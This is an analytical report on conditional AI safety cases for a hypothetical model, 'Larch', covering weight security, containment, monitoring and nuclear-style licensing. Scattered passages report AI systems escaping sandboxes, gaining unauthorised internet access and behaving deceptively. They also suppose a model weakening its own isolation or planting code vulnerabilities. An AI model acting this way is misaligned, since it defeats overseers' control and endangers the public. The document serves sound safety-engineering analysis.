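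Rushby adds that one component shouldn't control another's progress. If a program sends data and then waits for an acknowledgement, a failure in the receiver stops the sender too. The same rule would make sense for Larch's monitoring, which should be able to raise an alarm or cut a connection without waiting for a reply from Larch.

Even this narrower approach had little official acceptance. In the later slides of *Compositional Certification*, Rushby writes that no stringent certification regime he knew of endorsed it. The US aviation regulator certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, though it had some weak mechanisms for smaller components. A more hopeful report from the SCSC, the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, says modular safety cases could limit how much work engineers have to redo after a change they anticipated, but that they may first need a separate argument that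 the partitioning works.

### Designing a part before the car

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part without knowing which car it will go into. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context", and Part 10 of the standard has a separate clause on it (ISO, 2012).

*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, lists the documents the supplier has to produce. For a braking chip, the supplier would first write down what it expects of the car. Its "assumptions of use" cover timing limits and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, and its "assumptions of environment" cover interfaces, electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier derives safety requirements from the hazards it assumes, then designs the chip, analyses how it could fail and validates it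 under the assumed conditions. Finally, it writes a safety manual explaining how the carmaker must integrate, configure, test and validate the chip.

The safety manual matters even for parts with no safety function. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, uses "implicitly safe" for software that has no safety function but has certain guaranteed properties, such as a limit on how long it runs. The term applies only under the conditions in the safety manual.

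This is probably the closest existing model for a conditional safety case, and Larch's evaluators could adopt the safety manual with few changes. There are two important differences, though. First, a chip supplier designs to a specification and knows fairly exactly how the chip responds to a given signal, whereas Larch's developer has to test its model to find out how it responds. Second, as Barrett and colleagues point out, standards such as ISO 26262 can define how much assurance work is enough for a given level of risk, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent standard and must decide for themselves.

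### Assumptions that the evaluators don't test

Common Criteria (2017) is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. An evaluation starts from a document called a security target, which normally lists the threats, the relevant policies and any assumptions about the product's surroundings. The assumptions might be that the administrators' consoles are in a restricted area, that users don't write down their passwords, or that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network.

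The security target then divides the solution into objectives for the product and objectives for its environment. Every assumption must correspond to at least one objective for the environment. The evaluators examine only the product. They conclude that the product and its environment together counter the listed threats, on the explicit condition that the product meets its requirements and the environment achieves its objectives.

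Common Criteria allows assumptions only about the environment, because the evaluation is meant to test claims about the product. A safety case that assumed Larch wouldn't try to leave its sandbox would break this rule, and the evaluators would have to provide evidence for the claim instead. Even the simplest kind of evaluation, which doesn't require a statement of threats or assumptions, requires one of the objectives for the environment. AI safety cases would benefit from both rules.

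The standard's examples also show that authors can often state a condition without saying how to meet it, though they don't always do so. One example objective allows physical access only to administrators and the maintenance staff they accompany, which a company could achieve with locks, guards or both. Another requires a workstation with a named version of an operating system, which leaves almost no choice about how to meet it.

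The weakness is that the evaluators take the assumptions to be true and, in the standard's words, "they are not tested in any way". Another team may evaluate a firewall that the product depends on, but that is a separate exercise. A customer could therefore connect a certified product to the open internet and have much less protection than the certificate implies.

Other fields make the conditions of use part of the approval. Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification* that security evaluators may stay neutral about where a component will run, while the certification of a passenger aircraft includes assumptions about its use, such as no aerobatics. But writing down an assumption doesn't make people follow it. Rushby cites the pilot Tex Johnston, who rolled a Boeing 707 twice at an airshow in 1955.

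### Making someone accept the conditions

*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, deals with this problem by requiring a named senior official to review the evidence and decide whether to accept the risk before a federal agency can operate a computer system.

NIST calls protections shared by multiple systems common controls. For example, dozens of systems could "inherit" the guards and locks at one data centre. NIST explains that a separate official authorises the common controls and accepts the risk of providing them. The official responsible for a particular system doesn't have to repeat that full review, but must consider the current state of the controls. According to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces an entry from NIST's catalogue, this official must also accept the use of inherited controls before the system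 starts operating. Unlike under Common Criteria, an assumption about the data centre therefore can't remain untested indefinitely.

NIST also provides for type authorisation. The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for Type Authorization under Army Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes how one set of documents and one decision can cover many identical copies of a system. Each copy must go into an environment that meets the criteria in those documents and the installation instructions. An official can therefore approve the system before knowing everywhere it will be installed. This is the strongest practical support for a conditional safety case. If Larch's developer used this method for the bank that wanted its own copy, the developer would state the criteria in advance, and the bank would have to show that its cloud host met them. However, the copies have to be identical, and a version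 of Larch connected to the bank's database may behave quite differently from the version the evaluators tested.

The official can also reopen a decision. An authorisation to operate has an end date, and if an event raises the risk above the level previously accepted, the official can order a full review or one focused on the event. NIST also allows an official to authorise a system briefly so that staff can test it before all the controls are fully in place, with restrictions such as fewer users and more logging. The fourth premise depends on someone having the authority to say no, and these rules give the official that authority.

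### What changes when there is an attacker

The strongest objection to the argument comes from *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013). Bloomfield and his colleagues take an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, and consider how each claim would change if someone were trying to attack the device.

The outline starts with the claim that the device works acceptably in use. To support this, the developer argues that the device works now and will keep working, that staff have configured it correctly, and that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the evaluators examined. Adding an attacker affects almost all of these claims. The equivalence claim, for example, becomes much more important because someone could tamper with the device between evaluation and delivery. In Larch's case, a disloyal employee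 could alter the weights after the evaluation, and the safety case would then describe a different model from the one delivered.

The claim about the future becomes harder to support too. Engineers normally consider events such as component failures, but Bloomfield and colleagues add that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of the equipment. They also consider threats to the evidence, such as a testing tool rigged not to report what it finds. New security functions can also conflict with reliability, for example if an infusion pump's access controls lock out a nurse, so engineers may have to compromise between the two.

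They conclude that a significant part of the safety case has to address security explicitly, and that doing so sometimes requires substantial design changes. If that is right, security can't be a single figure that someone fills in later. In *Security-informed safety*, the UK's National Protective Security Authority likewise calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the impact of security.

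But Bloomfield and colleagues don't rule out writing the safety case first. They mainly object to expecting the first version to stay unchanged. Their method is for systems that already have a safety case and need security added to it. They also accept that some claims, such as those about a building's perimeter security, may be outside the scope of the case, as long as the assumptions are explicit, and they suggest linking claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them.

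They also distinguish between threats that engineers design for and threats beyond those, including unknown ones. A conditional safety case can list the first kind, but it can't turn an unknown threat into a condition that someone can check. There is also little experience to draw on. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) was written partly because engineers had little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

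### Agents and their tools

Claims about a system are harder to separate from claims about its environment when the system is an AI model. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident suggested that how readily a model attacks the systems around it depends heavily on its instructions and software. A claim such as "Larch rarely attacks the systems around it" is therefore partly a claim about the instructions and software people give it.

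The evaluators could deal with this by assessing Larch with a fixed set of tools and treating any other set as a different system. This would work well enough for a chat service, but it is less practical for agents. If customers can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all thoroughly. The evaluators could test the most dangerous combinations and argue that the others are no worse, but two tools that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together, such as one that reads confidential files and one that sends email.

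The tools also change after the evaluation. The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, says that the description of the environment has to remain correct throughout the system's life and that its assumptions may need monitoring. For Larch, an engineer could automate much of this by configuring the service not to start if its tools don't match the list in the safety case.

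### New findings can change the security conditions

The third premise, that the conditions don't depend on the evaluation's results, is false in general. The rough formula for yearly risk, H(1 − f) + pH, shows why. If the developer wants to keep the risk at or below some limit R, the chance of theft has to satisfy:

p ≤ R/H − (1 − f)

The right-hand side includes Larch's unguarded harm, H, and the share of it that safeguards prevent, f, both of which the evaluators are trying to measure. Suppose the limit is 3 and they expect H to be 100 and f to be 99%. The highest acceptable chance of theft is then 2%. If testing shows that H is 200, that chance falls to 0.5%, so doubling H makes the condition four times as strict. If H is 300, the harm that gets past the safeguards uses up the whole limit, and the weights would have to be impossible to steal.

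The same finding could also attract stronger attackers, so the developer would have to meet a stricter condition against a greater threat. A condition that names the attacker, such as "the data centre withstands criminal syndicates", would be out of date as soon as the testers reported their result.

The developer can partly repair the argument by putting the formula in the safety case instead of a fixed percentage. The formula then stays the same while the percentage it produces changes with the evaluation results. But the final condition isn't known until the evaluation is complete. The evaluators can write the safety case before anyone has set the security requirements, but the people setting those requirements can't safely finish until they see the results.

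### A model that can weaken its own environment

A more serious problem arises if Larch can damage the protections its safety case assumes, as OpenAI's agents could have done in July if the secrets they reached had given access to the weights. In the formula, p would then depend on what Larch can do, even though the safety case treats p as a fact about the data centre.

Rushby requires that something outside the program enforce partitioning, so Larch should have no accounts or permissions on the systems that isolate it, record its activity or store its weights. But software partitions may not be enough for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Older aircraft used a separate computer for each function, which Rushby describes as expensive but a natural barrier to faults. Running the monitoring on separate machines would provide a similar barrier, and would probably be worth the cost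 for a model with strong hacking abilities.

Physical separation still wouldn't block every route. If staff use Larch to write code for the data centre, Larch could introduce a vulnerability without breaking out of its sandbox. A reviewer who studied only the network connections between Larch and the data centre would miss this. The developer could have people or a different model review such code, or not use Larch for that work.

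The safety case should therefore include a condition that the isolation system can withstand Larch itself as well as outside attackers. Security engineers can be responsible for meeting this condition, but they need the evaluators' latest results to know what Larch can do.

### How AI safety cases handle security assumptions

In the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues examine, the claim about conventional attacks is strong because it doesn't depend on any assumption about filters or account bans. It resembles the worst case Rushby describes, in which a component stays safe whatever the other components do.

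The template's claim about novel attacks is weaker. Feakins and colleagues criticise it because the safety case supports it directly with evidence, without an argument that explains why the evidence is enough. The omission matters because the developer would have to state its assumptions in that argument, including that it can still monitor the model and withdraw it.

A developer also has to decide how strong a claim to make. Barrett and colleagues explain that it can make a very strong claim with less confidence, or a weaker, numerical claim with more. Adding a condition also weakens a claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the yearly risk is at most 3 if the chance of theft is at most 2%, but only 70% confident that theft is that unlikely. If the two judgements are independent, the safety case supports only about 67% confidence that the risk is at most 3, and a decision-maker who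 sees only the 95% figure would be seriously misled.

Feakins and colleagues would probably dislike a conditional safety case. They quote a definition under which a safety case applies to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a document that leaves the environment open is only part of a safety case. But they also want developers to start the safety case early in development. Larch's developer can't know the final environment at that stage, so the first versions have to rely on assumptions. The two views are compatible if the developer keeps revising the document.

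Their warning about "paper safety" is harder to answer. They use the term for safety cases that merely confirm a decision someone has already made. A list of conditions that nobody checks would be an example, because it would make the document look more careful without making the model safer.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has only one sentence on weight security, which shows how easily this could happen. Turning that sentence into a condition with a limit, a test and a responsible person would improve the safety case considerably, even if the developer could only guess at the limit.

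### A promised risk of 3

Suppose Larch's developer promises to keep the yearly risk at or below 3, in the same invented units as before. H is 100 and the safeguards prevent 99% of the harm. The hosted service then contributes 1 to the risk and theft contributes 100p, so the developer can keep its promise if p, the yearly chance of theft, is at most 2%. The evaluators write this condition into the safety case and finish their work.

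A year later, a government agency sets security requirements for Larch. The developer meets all of them, and a panel of outside experts estimates that the remaining chance of theft is 4% a year. The total risk is now 1% + 4% = 5% a year. The developer can't keep its promise, even though nobody has broken a security rule or made a mistake in the evaluation.

The safety team can't solve this by improving the safeguards. Even perfect safeguards would only remove the 1 from the hosted service and leave a risk of 4 from theft. Switching off the public service would have the same effect, because the weights would still be there to steal. The limit of 3 allows only these combinations:

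| Yearly chance of theft (p) | Harm the safeguards must prevent (f) |
|---|---|
| 1% | At least 98% |
| 2% | At least 99% |
| 2.5% | At least 99.5% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 4% | Impossible |

A table like this would be more useful to the agency than the single figure of 2%. It shows that the agency has some freedom up to 3% if the developer can improve its safeguards, but none above that. If the agency had seen the table before setting its requirements, it would have known that 4% was too high.

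The developer could now improve security until the chance of theft is 2%, perhaps by removing copies or moving the weights to a better-protected site. Or it could try to make Larch itself less dangerous. With a 4% chance of theft and 99% effective safeguards, the total risk is 5% of H, so H would have to fall from 100 to 60 to meet the limit of 3. That might mean retraining Larch without some dangerous material, which would be slow and expensive, and a capable thief might restore what was missing. The developer could instead ask whoever accepted the limit of 3 to accept 5. That may be a legitimate decision, but they should make it openly.

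The condition is harder to check than the calculation makes it look, because any figure for the chance of theft is a judgement. One expert might reasonably say 1% and another 10%, so a panel can't reliably distinguish 2% from 4%. The developer should leave a margin, for instance by aiming for 1%, and should combine the estimate with observable evidence, such as whether outside testers managed to copy a dummy file. The second premise is therefore only partly true for weight theft, since the evaluators can write the condition without saying how to meet it, but nobody can check it directly.

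The developer could also use Rushby's idea of ranked guarantees. It would normally promise a risk of at most 3, as long as the estimated chance of theft was no more than 2%. If the estimate rose to between 2% and 4%, the developer would promise a risk of at most 5 and would have, say, 30 days to reduce how many copies existed and how many people had access. Above 4%, it would take the weights offline. The agency could then see in advance what would happen if security turned out worse than expected.

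### Who checks each assumption

The theft condition isn't the only assumption in Larch's safety case. A reasonably complete list for a hosted service might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Test | What reopens the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance of theft is at most 2% | The developer's head of security | Outside testers try to copy a dummy file from the data centre, and independent experts estimate the chance of theft | An estimate above 2%, a break-in, or signs that stronger attackers want Larch |
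| Every copy of the weights is on a register and at an approved site | The head of infrastructure | Staff search the company's storage every month and compare the results with the register | A new host, a licensed copy or an unregistered file |
| Larch runs only with the tools and permissions in the safety case | The product team, or the customer for its own systems | Software compares the actual settings with the list before each release | A new tool or wider network access |
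| The weights and filters in use are the ones the evaluators tested | The operations team | Software compares digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the files | A mismatch, further training or a change to the filters |
| The isolation and monitoring systems can withstand Larch | The engineers who run those systems | Testers instruct Larch to break out of a replica that contains only dummy passwords | A successful escape, an unexplained gap in the logs, or better results in hacking tests |

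Each assumption's owner should be able to make it true. A safety evaluator can't own the theft condition, for example, because the evaluator doesn't control the data centre. If a cloud host controls part of the security, the head of security needs a contract that allows inspections. If a customer owns an assumption, the developer needs a way to find out when the customer changes something.

H and f aren't on the list because they are claims the evaluators have to prove. But the 2% limit depends on them, so a new result for either should lead to a new limit. The head of security should hear the new limit the same day, even if the details of the result are too sensitive to share. A message such as "The limit is now 0.5%" would be enough to start work.

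Reopening the safety case may require repeating only part of the review. A developer that fixes jailbreaks every day couldn't carry out a complete review after each fix, so the safety case could define in advance which updates are routine and require only a short repeat of the relevant tests for them, as long as the results stay within agreed limits. A larger change, such as giving Larch open internet access, would need a new evaluation of its behaviour but perhaps not a new inspection of the data centre.

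The list can contain only assumptions that someone thought of. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws in the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. For a conditional safety case, at least one of these outsiders should be a security engineer, who is more likely to ask about backups, repair technicians or a cloud host going bankrupt.

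The fourth premise depends more on law and management than on engineering. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that follow it to revisit their safety justification when its conditions fail, but Executive Order 14409 has no comparable requirement. Where the law doesn't require this, the developer could give one executive the power to stop Larch when an assumption fails, though that executive would still work for the company that wants to sell Larch.

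Every assumption also needs a date by which its owner must test it. If the date passes without a test, the developer should treat the assumption as false and apply the fallback limits. This reverses the Common Criteria rule that untested assumptions count as true, and it gives owners a good reason to test on time.

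## The order of design, review and licensing

Larch's weights may already exist while the evaluators are writing a conditional safety case, so the developer also has to decide when to do the security work. It could choose a level of security before training starts, based on a forecast, evaluate Larch first and improve security afterwards, or leave security to whoever runs the model. It could also evaluate Larch and work on security in parallel, stopping at hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until someone has checked a stated condition.

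### Danger before the public launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, criticises policies that treat the public launch as the deadline for safety and security checks. METR accepts that this makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can harm the public while still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. This misbehaviour could start during training.

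METR notes in a footnote that taking a model offline ends the risk from customers and stopping internal use ends the risk from employees, but stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. It therefore recommends securing the weights before developing a more powerful model, forecasting what the next model will be able to do, and testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and again before launch.

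The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further by asking governments to require safety guarantees before development begins. Larch's developer couldn't honestly give such a guarantee, since it learns most of what Larch can do by training and testing it. METR's proposal is easier to act on because it asks for forecasts and repeated checks.

The events of 2026 support METR's position mainly on the danger from the model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A review timed for the public launch would have come too late in both cases. The incidents are much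 weaker evidence about theft by outsiders or misuse by staff.

One finding from July complicates METR's advice to test earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI sees this as support for releasing models in steps and learning from each step. This fits METR's argument if few people use the model at first and its own access is limited.

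OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. It also reported that OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Cancelling the launch protected customers, but as long as the company keeps the weights, someone could still steal them.

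### Two years of exposure

Invented figures make the four orders easier to compare. Suppose test results arrive six months after Larch's first checkpoint worth stealing, and stronger security takes a year to build. The yearly chance of theft is 5% without the stronger security and 1% with it. If operators hold their own copies, suppose there are ten operators, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing its copy.

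| Order | Exposed during training and testing | Exposed after launch | Chance of theft over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first, from a correct forecast | Well-protected weights | Well-protected weights and a hosted service | 2% |
| Evaluation first, security after | Weights under the old security | The same weights, until the upgrade is finished | 8% |
| Security left to operators | The developer's own copy | Ten more copies | 33% from the operators' copies alone |
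| In parallel, with hold points | Weights whose protection depends on where the hold points are | Well-protected weights and a hosted service | 2% to 3% |

The 8% comes from 18 months at the old rate (six waiting for results and twelve building the new security) followed by six months at the new rate. Even a perfect evaluation would not change this figure, because the weights would still spend 18 months under the old security.

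### Setting security from a forecast

Anthropic did something close to this in November 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI), the company moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that the security work includes better protection of the weights. Anthropic has also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continue.

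Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when its security is ready. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed to investors, in its October share prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but that is little indication of whether the new security will be enough.

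If Larch's developer forecasts too much danger, it pays for protection it didn't need and loses time to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the developer forecasts too little danger, the weights are kept in a building that isn't secure enough, and most of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. The developer therefore has a reason to forecast low, which is a good argument for having someone else set the forecast, or at least a minimum.

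### Evaluating first

Setting security requirements after the evaluation avoids paying for unnecessary security and bases the requirements on evidence about the actual model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly follows this order. A model that reaches "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" capability needs further safeguards during development. If developers learn from a test that a model is Critical, some of its development has already happened.

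On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It then required its strictest security for all Astra work, and many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to stronger systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said meeting the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays. The Hugging Face incident also prompted the changes, so not all of these costs and delays came from learning about Astra late.

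OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, but this suggests that the pause had also delayed some of the research meant to make the models safer. A developer that leaves security until after the evaluation may also be unable to continue the evaluation safely.

This order relies on an implicit forecast. By training Larch under ordinary security, the developer assumes that the weights won't be dangerous before the results come in and the upgrade is finished. If that is wrong, the public bears the risk of theft for those 18 months and the developer bears the cost of the interruption.

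### Leaving security to the operator

A bank or hospital that runs its own copy of Larch knows its own building, staff and suppliers better than the developer does. Making it responsible for security also fits the principle that whoever controls a system should be responsible for it. But an operator usually can't judge what a thief could do with Larch, because the evaluators' most useful findings may be secret.

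The risk of theft depends as much on the number of copies as on the average operator's security. If nine operators each have a 1% yearly chance of theft and one careless operator has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% a year, and more than half of that is due to the careless operator. The risk would be higher if a thief could choose which operator to target. An operator that underestimates the danger bears some of the loss, but the developer loses control of its product, strangers may suffer the worst harm, and the other operators gain very little from having been careful.

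Larch's developer could reduce the problem by stating security conditions before licensing a copy, as in the US Army's type authorisation. Someone would then have to refuse operators that didn't meet the conditions, and the developer would lose those sales.

### Working in parallel, with hold points

Hold points are a long-established practice in engineering, including nuclear construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a related idea for AI, a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, with a delay if they aren't ready. A hold point gives such a promise a place in the schedule, so that a developer can't discover the capability and then carry on while it considers what to do. For Larch, the main ones might be:

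1. **Before pre-training:** the site, chips and staff vetting are good enough for the most dangerous model the developer can reasonably expect, because these take longest to change.
2. **Before the first checkpoint worth stealing:** encryption, access limits and the register of copies are working, and outsiders have tested them.
3. **Before training with tools:** the test environment contains the latest checkpoint.
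4. **Before employees use Larch for ordinary work:** testers have measured its dangerous capabilities, and monitoring is running.
5. **Before launch:** the public filters work, and the weight security matches the final results.

The second hold point is the hardest to place, because nobody knows exactly when a partly trained model becomes worth stealing. The developer could set it early, for example at a tenth of the planned computing, and accept that training may stop sooner than necessary.

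Suppose the security work starts nine months before that checkpoint is due and takes a year. If the developer pauses training for three months, the chance of theft over the next two years is about 2%. If the developer keeps training and pauses only before internal use, the weights spend three months under the old security and the chance is about 3%. The later pause doesn't protect weights that already exist, but this plan is still much better than waiting for the evaluation before starting the security work.

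A wrong forecast can delay the developer. If it had rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and could do nothing else with them, a three-month delay would cost about $220 million. In practice it could use the chips for smaller projects, but it would still have a strong reason to declare the condition met, so the result depends a great deal on who checks the condition.

By November, OpenAI had adopted a version of this order. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once people start to use the model. An internal advisory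 group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The two companies now agree on much of this order. Amodei's legislative proposals include a risk assessment when training or internal use begins, and would let the authorities stop training if security doesn't match a model's capabilities, Mynavi News reports. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

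Enforcement is less settled. OpenAI said in September that its proposed international standards were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, so a hold point would be binding only in countries that made it law.

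### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, nine days after the DNS incident. It applies safety cases to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. It aims for a documented argument, covering containment among other things, before a training run goes ahead. Feakins and colleagues similarly call for safety cases that begin during development.

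The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main parts:

- **Alignment:** the developer cleans up training tasks, penalises models that cheat and measures how often they recognise a test. Above set limits, the run may not continue.
- **Containment:** testers use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandbox, the servers that host it and the outer network, then repair any gaps. They also attack every service the model can reach, such as a stored copy of web pages.
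- **Monitoring:** software watches the model's actions, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run before harm occurs. It keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can later edit.

Testing the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run partly addresses the risk that a model could weaken its own environment, because the checkpoint attacking the sandbox is nearly the same model the sandbox has to contain. But training then resumes and produces a stronger model, so Larch's safety case would have to specify how much further training each successful test permits. The tests also need their own safety analysis, because they deliberately encourage Larch to escape.

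thezvi lists the people whose approval the proposal requires, namely the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff would also hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto as well. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because an attempt reveals something about the model, while its failure may reveal only that the sandbox was good enough this time.

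The proposal is much narrower than a full safety case for Larch. It covers only reinforcement learning, so it leaves out deployment and pre-training, when the first checkpoints worth stealing appear. Its containment measures are mainly meant to keep a model from escaping. A network with no route to the internet also hinders thieves, but it does little to stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

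### How the United States licenses reactors

Nuclear power is the most developed precedent for deciding safety and security in stages. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews both, so its history is mainly about when each review happens.

Until 1989, a company building an American reactor needed two licences. It first obtained a construction permit, using a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. When the plant was well advanced and much of the concrete was in place, it applied for an operating licence, submitting the final design and the detailed plans for guards and physical protection.

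The builder risked losing its whole investment to a late disagreement. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local and state authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Electricity customers paid much of the bill. The dispute concerned emergency planning, not security, but it shows that customers can end up paying when regulators leave an essential condition until after construction.

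The NRC added another route in 1989, and companies can settle different questions at different times under it:

| Stage | What the NRC decides | Security matters it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit (optional) | Whether the site is suitable | Whether adequate security would be possible there |
| Design certification | Whether a standard design is safe, wherever someone builds it | Barriers, protected rooms and other features built into the design |
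| Combined licence | Whether a company may build and, if it passes the final checks, operate a plant | Guards, training, cybersecurity and the plan for responding to an attack |
| Before fuel enters the protected area | Whether the plant is ready for it | The security programme must be working |

A certified design gives the builder legal finality, which means the NRC normally won't reopen settled questions for each new plant. Under new hearing rules that apply from December 2026, a combined licence using a certified design also generally follows a faster track than one without it, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). But finality has limits, as Westinghouse found when it redesigned its AP1000 reactor after certification.

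The NRC also decides what kind of attack a plant must withstand. It describes this "design basis threat" publicly in general terms and keeps the details secret. Because the NRC sets the threat, a company planning a reactor can't assume weaker attackers to save money. A developer following the EU's Code of Practice for AI, by contrast, has to decide for itself whether to plan for an attack by a foreign state.

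### The newer American rules

A third route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It is meant for advanced reactors, and companies may still use either of the older routes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Part 53 also lets developers complete licensing in stages, as the National Association of Manufacturers' *Long-Awaited NRC Rule Clears Path for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* reports.

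Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning. This assessment estimates how likely different accidents are and how bad they would be, and under the older routes it mostly supplements fixed requirements. Under Part 53, a reactor whose worst plausible release is small could justify different protection from a large conventional one. The formula for Larch's acceptable chance of theft works in much the same way.

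Another rule, published in November, separates safety from security more firmly. It would limit the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy", and would treat physical security, threat assessment and mock attacks as outside its reviews. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC's own staff would still examine both safety and security. But as risk analysis becomes more important to security planning, the outside experts best able to find errors in that analysis may not see how planners use it.

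The NRC also finalised a rule in October that lets companies reuse results from reactors the energy and defence departments have tested. Companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Critics worried that classified data would weaken civilian oversight and that the departments' risk thresholds differ from commercial ones, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

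This is similar to Larch's move from internal use to public release. Months of good behaviour by the model in employees' hands are useful evidence, but the developer should have to list what has changed, such as the users, the tools and the filters. A reviewer should be especially careful if some of the earlier results are secret.

### Britain's joint review

In Britain's Generic Design Assessment, regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has applied to build it on a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses safety and security, and environmental regulators assess waste and discharges. After the scope is agreed, the regulators look for fundamental problems and then examine the details. If the design passes, the nuclear regulator issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation.

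The vendor has to explain the security of the generic design while it is still cheap to move a wall or a control room. After the assessment, an operator still needs a site licence and an approved security plan that covers the actual plant's fences, guards and local threats. The law doesn't require a generic assessment, but a vendor that skips it may find serious problems much later.

The regulators have also accepted designs conditionally. In December 2011 they gave the EPR, a French design, an interim confirmation with 31 unresolved issues. They gave full confirmation a year later, after the vendors had resolved the issues. This is a useful model for a conditional safety case because the conditions were listed publicly and the interim confirmation did not permit construction.

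It is also slow. The assessment of the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000 took about five years, from 2017 to 2022, and Larch would be obsolete by the end of a review that long.

### Measures that get in each other's way

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires designers to integrate safety and security measures so that neither compromises the other. Its international safety advisory group explained why in a 2010 report on nuclear power plants. A thick containment building improves both safety and security because it holds radioactive material in and keeps attackers out. But a locked door that delays an intruder can also delay an operator trying to reach a valve in an emergency. Since 2009, US rules have required power reactor operators to check for such conflicts before changing a plant.

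Larch's developer would face similar conflicts. A strict limit on outgoing data makes the weights harder to steal, but it may also stop an outside monitor from receiving full transcripts. Security staff might deny external evaluators the weight access they need for fine-tuning tests. Conversely, safety staff might keep many old checkpoints to study how a fault developed, giving a thief more files to look for. The developer can usually find a compromise, such as bringing the monitor or the evaluators inside the protected site, but providing space and computers for them is much easier before the site is finished.

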